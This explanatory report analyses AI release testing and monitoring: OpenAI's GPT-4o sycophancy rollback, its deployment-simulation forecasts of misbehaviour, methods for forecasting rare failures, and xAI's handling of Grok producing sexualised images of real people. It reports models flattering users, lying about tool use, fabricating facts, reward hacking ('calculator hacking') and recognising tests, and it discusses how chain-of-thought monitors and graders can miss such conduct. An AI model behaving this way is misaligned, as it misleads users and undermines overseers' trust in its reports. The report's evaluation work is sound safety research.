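According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried these on some users in *A/B tests*, which compare how people respond to different versions. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

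HH also did well in most of OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which use fixed sets of prompts to test personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations could block a release, but OpenAI says these focused mostly on malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes topics such as health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no criterion for it that an update could fail. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

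### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained on social media about unearned praise from the model. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. On Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported his comment and his promise of a fix.

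OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That day, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a stopgap, because instructions can only partly counteract what a model has learned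 in training.

The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that all users had an older version by late Tuesday 29 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published the more detailed account on 2 May.

OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates applied to it too. OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version meets the criterion, and OpenAI did not yet have a release test that could check this. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

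### Why the signals misled

The A/B test measured approval, which sycophancy raises. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in training, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get them. A high return rate was also a poor measure of safety, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them.

Timing made the ratings even less informative. Someone who asks about a business plan can rate the answer immediately, but may not find out that the plan was bad until a year later, after the A/B test has ended.

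Testers liked a version that the public then ridiculed, possibly because a compliment looks reasonable to the person who receives it and becomes absurd only when users compare screenshots and find that ChatGPT has called them all geniuses. An A/B test also reports averages, so a version can win even if millions of people dislike it. Because millions of users can still be a minority, the complaints on social media did not show how common sycophancy was.

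OpenAI could have detected the problem before release by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing how often each one flattered the user. It could also have measured sycophancy in real use. If 5% of the old version's answers were sycophantic and the update raised that to 10%, random samples of about 435 answers from each version would have given OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At a minute per answer, two people could have read all 870 in a day. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for other problems, such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

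Some OpenAI staff had doubts about the update before its release. Experienced model designers talk to each new version before it is released, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI writes that some of them found that the update felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI heard doubts but released the update anyway because users had responded well.

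A better sycophancy test would have helped the testers make their case, but they also needed some power over the release. OpenAI could have given them that power without a permanent veto, by requiring a targeted test whenever several experts raised the same concern and delaying the release until it had the result.

### Promises and later system cards

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

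On paper, this meant that testers' doubts could block a launch, which they could not do in April. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be enough to block one or who would decide.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, describes the promised test. OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and might provoke sycophancy, then scored their answers. It also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests.

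| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change in real use compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | — |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 69% less for free users, 75% less for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast model's offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the test roughly predicted the improvement in real use. This is encouraging, though the offline score and the rate in real use are different measures. Both percentages are relative reductions, so they don't show how much sycophancy remained. A 69% reduction leaves 3.1% of answers sycophantic if the earlier rate was 10%, and 0.31% if it was 1%.

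OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it carries a risk similar to that of thumbs-up ratings. If the same grader scores the model in both training and testing, the model can learn forms of flattery that the grader misses and still score well. Occasional checks by people who did not help design the grader would help detect this.

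Sycophancy then became harder to track, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) contains no sycophancy score. It does report a related test of emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both new models did slightly worse on this test than their predecessors. In early A/B tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor, while GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do worse, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released both models, said it was investigating, and continued the measurements after launch.

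The release may have been reasonable, since the faster model still did better than the version from August. But without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered blocking the launch over the decline or simply accepted it. The company also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

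OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report safety tests that include long simulated conversations about emotional reliance, but they give no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI also replayed real conversations with both models before release to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception. It promised to use sycophancy tests but not to publish every result, so it may still run them internally. The public can therefore confirm that OpenAI built a sycophancy test, but not that a bad score would now stop a release.

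Outside researchers can measure sycophancy, though their results depend on how they access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their ordinary apps and through the *API*, the interface that software developers use. In both settings, every model received the same 1,000 prompts, adapted from ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy test. A 2024 version of GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the user, avoided being direct or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

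For moral questions, the study used paired accounts of the same conflict, one from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is adapting its verdict to whoever is asking, and researchers can detect this without an AI judge. With 1,000 prompts, a sycophancy rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect moderate differences. Sycophancy differed between the app and the API, the main finding stated in the paper's title, so an API test may misjudge what ordinary users experience.

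Checking single answers also misses cases where a model gives way only after a user has argued with it for a while. *SPINE* (2026) tests models under this kind of sustained pressure.

### Users as the monitor

OpenAI argues that evaluations can't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The April episode partly supports this, since the company changed the system prompt within four days of starting the rollout and completed the rollback a day or two later. A developer that could not reverse its updates would have done much worse.

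But the speed of the rollback depended heavily on users who noticed the flattery and complained. OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision before the rollback, it harmed about 5,000 people who had not agreed to test a new personality.

Complaints also tend to come from users who recognize flattery, because those who believe it see nothing to complain about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These users were delighted, so their thumbs-up ratings would have made the model look better.

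The need to learn from real use is also a weaker defence when the problem was foreseeable. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic, and its own experts had doubts about the update. Public complaints got the most blatant version withdrawn, but a milder one stayed in place for months. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy during the A/B test, as it later did for GPT-5, it could have learned from real use at much lower risk, because the test exposed only a small number of users.

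## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour before release

An A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update, exposes real users to a model before its developer knows how it behaves. OpenAI has since developed *deployment simulation*, in which a new model instead continues conversations that people had with an earlier one. OpenAI counts the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

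### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave when it replaces GPT-5.2. It takes five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list, and add any that matter.
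4. Fix a *grader* for each kind on the list. A grader is a language model with written instructions for recognising that behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

For example, a user asks for current train prices, and GPT-5.4 gives prices it claims to have looked up, although it never opened a website. The grader for lying about tools flags the reply. If this grader flags 200 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate in real use.

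A forecast rate of misbehaviour can be checked against real use after release, because the graders, and therefore the definition of a bad reply, stay the same. A score on an artificial test often has no counterpart in real use to check it against.

### The forecasts and what they had to beat

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the versions of these models that reason before answering. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are forms of misalignment, mostly deception such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

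The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it *preregistered* its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, by recording them and the planned statistical tests in a public archive. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the study, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the update.

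The team registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts rates more accurately than the assumption that every rate stays where it was with the previous model.
- It also forecasts them more accurately than *challenging prompts*, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

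Challenging prompts are deliberately hard, so models fail on them much more often than in real use. To forecast real rates from these results, the team fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' test scores to their real rates. Each line was fitted to only three points, which makes this alternative method easier to beat.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, a category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), while challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the team included the misalignment categories, which the challenging prompts don't measure, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

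These figures slightly overstate the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test couldn't indicate the direction of change. A developer also doesn't know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 changes in disallowed content, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

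The forecast rates were also usually close to the actual rates. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases).

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. ChatGPT invents facts much more often than it praises extremists, and any forecast that reflects such differences will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes.

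The formal tests support the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of bad replies they later counted. In the table below, *p* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05.

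| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | *p* against an unchanged rate | *p* against challenging prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered before release (6 March) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen (20 April) | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from challenging prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of an unchanged rate look less accurate than it was. Because the team corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat 0.047 as confirmation, even though the value is below 0.05. The study gives some evidence that the simulation forecasts better than challenging prompts, but no evidence that it forecasts better than assuming no change.

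Individual categories show why. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

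The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Developers need this kind of warning, and a forecast of no change would not have given it. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common instead. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tools in the scoring.

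Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly by construction, since the assumption of no change is always off by at least that factor in the first group. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasts of large changes are worth investigating before release, though forecasts of small ones may be just noise.

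The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which agreed with the third hypothesis. The threshold of 3 in 100,000 comes from the sample size. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The team assumed, but did not test, that its audit finds anything that occurs at least 10 times.

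### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then acts as though it had searched for information. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. When the team later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, its audit found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI. The evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, though, because the study found no other new kind of misalignment to test the audit on.

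OpenAI's simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

An error like this can have two sources. *Prompt error* arises when people ask GPT-5.4 different things from what they asked GPT-5.2. *Environment error* arises when the simulated model's software or tool results differ from those of the model that users talk to.

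To separate them, the team ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that people had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. If *F* is the original forecast, *S* the rate in this second simulation and *A* the actual rate, then

*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*).

The first ratio on the right is the prompt error, because only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, because only the surroundings differ. The largest prompt error in any category was a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking.

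The two errors can also cancel out. If a faulty environment halves a rate and outdated prompts double it, the forecast will be right by luck, and the forecast for the next release may be badly wrong if only one of the faults remains.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. That difference could easily matter for a behaviour that depends on the browser. They have since changed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much the errors have shrunk.

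Environment error is the easier of the two to handle because a developer can measure it in advance. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and compare the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones, which it already knows. If the simulation produces calculator hacking at a tenth of the real rate, the forecast for the next model is probably too low as well.

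Prompt error is harder to measure before release, but using more recent conversations may reduce it. Misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

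### Whether models recognise the simulation

Replaying real conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts don't look like a test. Williams and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test. One monitor searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another looked for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

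| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

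GPT-5.2 could identify almost every artificial test when asked. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test without reasoning about it. GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight on the mathematics problems, and there is little reason to expect that awareness of being tested changed its answers. The scheming tests are more worrying because a monitor rated the average influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at 50.5 out of 100 in these tests, compared with below 0.1 in real use. But the scheming average combines tests with very different results. About 6,000 of the 10,000 runs came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations. The model mentioned being tested in 44% of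 that test's runs, but never did so in several of the other tests.

The study's strongest result is that the simulation came close to real use on all three measures. This removes one common reason to distrust a good test score, which is that the model may have known it was being tested. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought can only find this awareness if the model writes it down. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this experiment, whereas a new model has to continue from an older model's replies and might notice that they don't sound like its own.

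### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A programming agent may read files, run commands and contact servers hundreds of times in a single task. The files and servers will have changed since the original task, so the developer can't simply repeat it. The developer also can't run an untested model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

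OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the response to each command. The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original tasks, GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, the team gave this copy the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

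A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of each task and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had refined the simulation over eight rounds against this judge, so a different judge might still be able to tell the two apart.

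When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the original work. That supports the method, but it is an easier test than a forecast because the same model tends to repeat steps whose results are already in the original record. When a new model takes a different route, the simulation has to invent more of the responses. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

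### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, but they can run a similar one on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

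Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is accurate enough to identify roughly which problems are common, but not to decide whether one model is safer than another in a particular category.

OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw chain of thought, which is another obstacle for outside researchers. When the graders didn't have it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a similar analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error about tripled without the reasoning.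 This is presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations are least accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so a model has few chances to lie about finishing a task. The same data did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in real use.

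Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in artificial scenarios, and their ranking was almost identical on both tests. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat picks up something about serious misalignment or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

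### What the simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They leave out ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to use Temporary Chats or withhold their data, in which case the measured rates of misuse would be too low.

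The simulation also stops after one reply. Harm that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on ChatGPT, may result from how the model's earlier replies shaped the conversation, but in the simulation the old model wrote those earlier replies. The forecast for emotional reliance was among the least accurate for GPT-5.4, at 10.6 per 100,000 against a real rate of 32.1. Simulating only one reply may have contributed to this underestimate, but environment error could also explain it, and early experiments with several replies brought no meaningful improvement.

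Agreement between forecast and outcome can also be misleading, because the same graders produce both figures. Suppose GPT-5.4 conceals its uncertainty in 500 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects only half of these cases. It will flag about 250 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will look accurate even though the model misbehaves twice as often as OpenAI thinks. False alarms also shift both figures equally. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it adds 10 per 100,000 to each figure, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm or extremism. OpenAI validated its graders for earlier system cards, but only people who read a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies can find errors that affect both figures.

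Several graders also rely on the chain of thought, for example to identify a fabricated fact when the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If later models reason less openly, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stays the same. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, counting misses behaviours too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. By the 3/*n* rule, a million replies without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in a million.

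### Forecasting the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict failures that never occur in testing. They estimate a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives a bad answer to it, rather than recording only whether it did. If a model explains how to make chlorine gas once in 1,000 attempts and refuses the rest, the query has an elicitation probability of 0.001. A test that asked only once would almost certainly have recorded a refusal.

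The method looks at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. It converts each probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with *n* queries, the worst query should be about the one that only 1 in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives its score,

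*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

which converts back into a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. If that probability is 10⁻⁴ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻³ for the worst in 1,000, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the worst query in 10,000 will elicit the behaviour 0.6% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 queries, even if the model refused every one of them when asked once.

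The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all settings, including smaller tests, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

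Small probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk too, and their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail if the highest scores stop following the fitted line before the size of the deployment is reached, or if the test leaves out the kinds of query that will turn out worst. If the main danger is a trick used in only 1 query in 50,000, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and the fitted line won't account for it. They tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as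 toxic, counting a reply that began with an offensive word as a failure, and it was too low for all eleven models.

One proposed remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. It trains the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line used for the forecast, and blocks changes that would make the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. The method might help a developer that knows which failure it is worried about, but the developer would still need a way to score that failure and training examples that resemble real use.

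A developer can also estimate the rate of rare failures without extrapolating, by using *importance sampling*, which makes the failures common and then corrects for having done so. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build an unsafe version of a model and use it to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to a particular query. Suppose 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is on average 10,000 times less likely to give those answers. The original's rate is then about 1 in 100,000, so sampling it directly would take about 100,000 answers to find one harmful one. Importance sampling gives a probability for each query, but the developer still has to know which queries people will send.

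### Turning a forecast into an alert level

Many monitoring plans don't specify what result would be surprising, but a developer can work this out from a forecast rate. If OpenAI forecasts 10 bad replies per 100,000 and grades 200,000 real replies a week, it should expect about 20 flags a week. If the forecast is too low by the typical factor of 1.5, there will be about 30 on average, and chance alone would raise the count to 40 or more in about 5% of weeks. OpenAI could therefore investigate whenever the weekly count reaches 40, twice the forecast.

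For GPT-5.4, the real rate was more than twice the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories: calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and false claims of real-world experience. An alert at twice the forecast rate doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because the forecast may have been wrong. But a developer that relied on the forecast to approve the release has reason to look again either way. Very rare behaviours need a wider margin, since a few extra cases can double the count.

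An alert based only on the forecast can miss a rate that is too high but expected. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 39.0 of 100,000 replies, compared with 11.4 for GPT-5. An alert set at twice the forecast of 25.1 would not have gone off. If OpenAI reset the alert level with every release, hateful content could keep increasing without triggering an alert. The developer also needs a fixed limit that doesn't change with the forecast. Williams and colleagues say forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but they don't set a rate at which OpenAI would hold one back.

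For rare and severe failures, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real queries. In the earlier example, a developer that wanted to keep this probability below 5% would reach its limit after about a million queries. At 100,000 queries a day, it would have about ten days to strengthen the safeguards. It could refit the line each day as new queries arrived. It would have to act sooner if attackers found a method that the original test had missed.

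## Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and Musk also owns X. OpenAI had forecast how often its models would misbehave, but xAI had published no criterion for this harm. The evidence on the scale of the harm comes from outsiders who counted the posts.

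### From release to restrictions

Grok's new "edit image" button let users alter any picture on X with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, based on AFP reporting, dates the button to just before Christmas, while Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives 29 December. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk at first joined in by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

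X began with a warning from its Safety account at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions. These included a ban on edits that put real people into revealing clothes and a block on the feature in places where it is illegal, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. X took 16 days to add these restrictions, even counting from 29 December.

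Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after the restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok made such images even when testers told it that the people shown did not consent, though the article does not date the tests.

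Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The week before the investigation opened, the European Commission had ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

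### What xAI's framework covered

The Risk Management Framework that applied when the feature appeared (xAI, 2025) covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical limit for each. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty had to stay below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

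Both limits are weak even for the risks they address. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the thresholds as near-meaningless and points out that xAI did not say whether Grok met the first one.

Neither limit applied to images of real people. The framework did require Grok to refuse requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others, which arguably include making sexual images of children. But xAI set no maximum for how often Grok could fail to refuse such requests, and the tests it named covered weapons, hacking, honesty and flattery.

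In its framework, xAI wrote that it "monitors public interaction with Grok" on X and responds rapidly to risks of the kind the framework describes. The company had therefore promised to monitor the platform where the sexualised images appeared, but the framework set no indicator or alert level for such images.

On 30 December, while the abuse was under way, xAI (2025) issued a new version to comply with California's SB 53. It kept both limits and made named "risk owners" responsible for spotting critical incidents through internal testing, real-time monitoring and public comments on X. The monitoring was to include automatic alerts when Grok breached a threshold, so a harm without a threshold could not trigger one.

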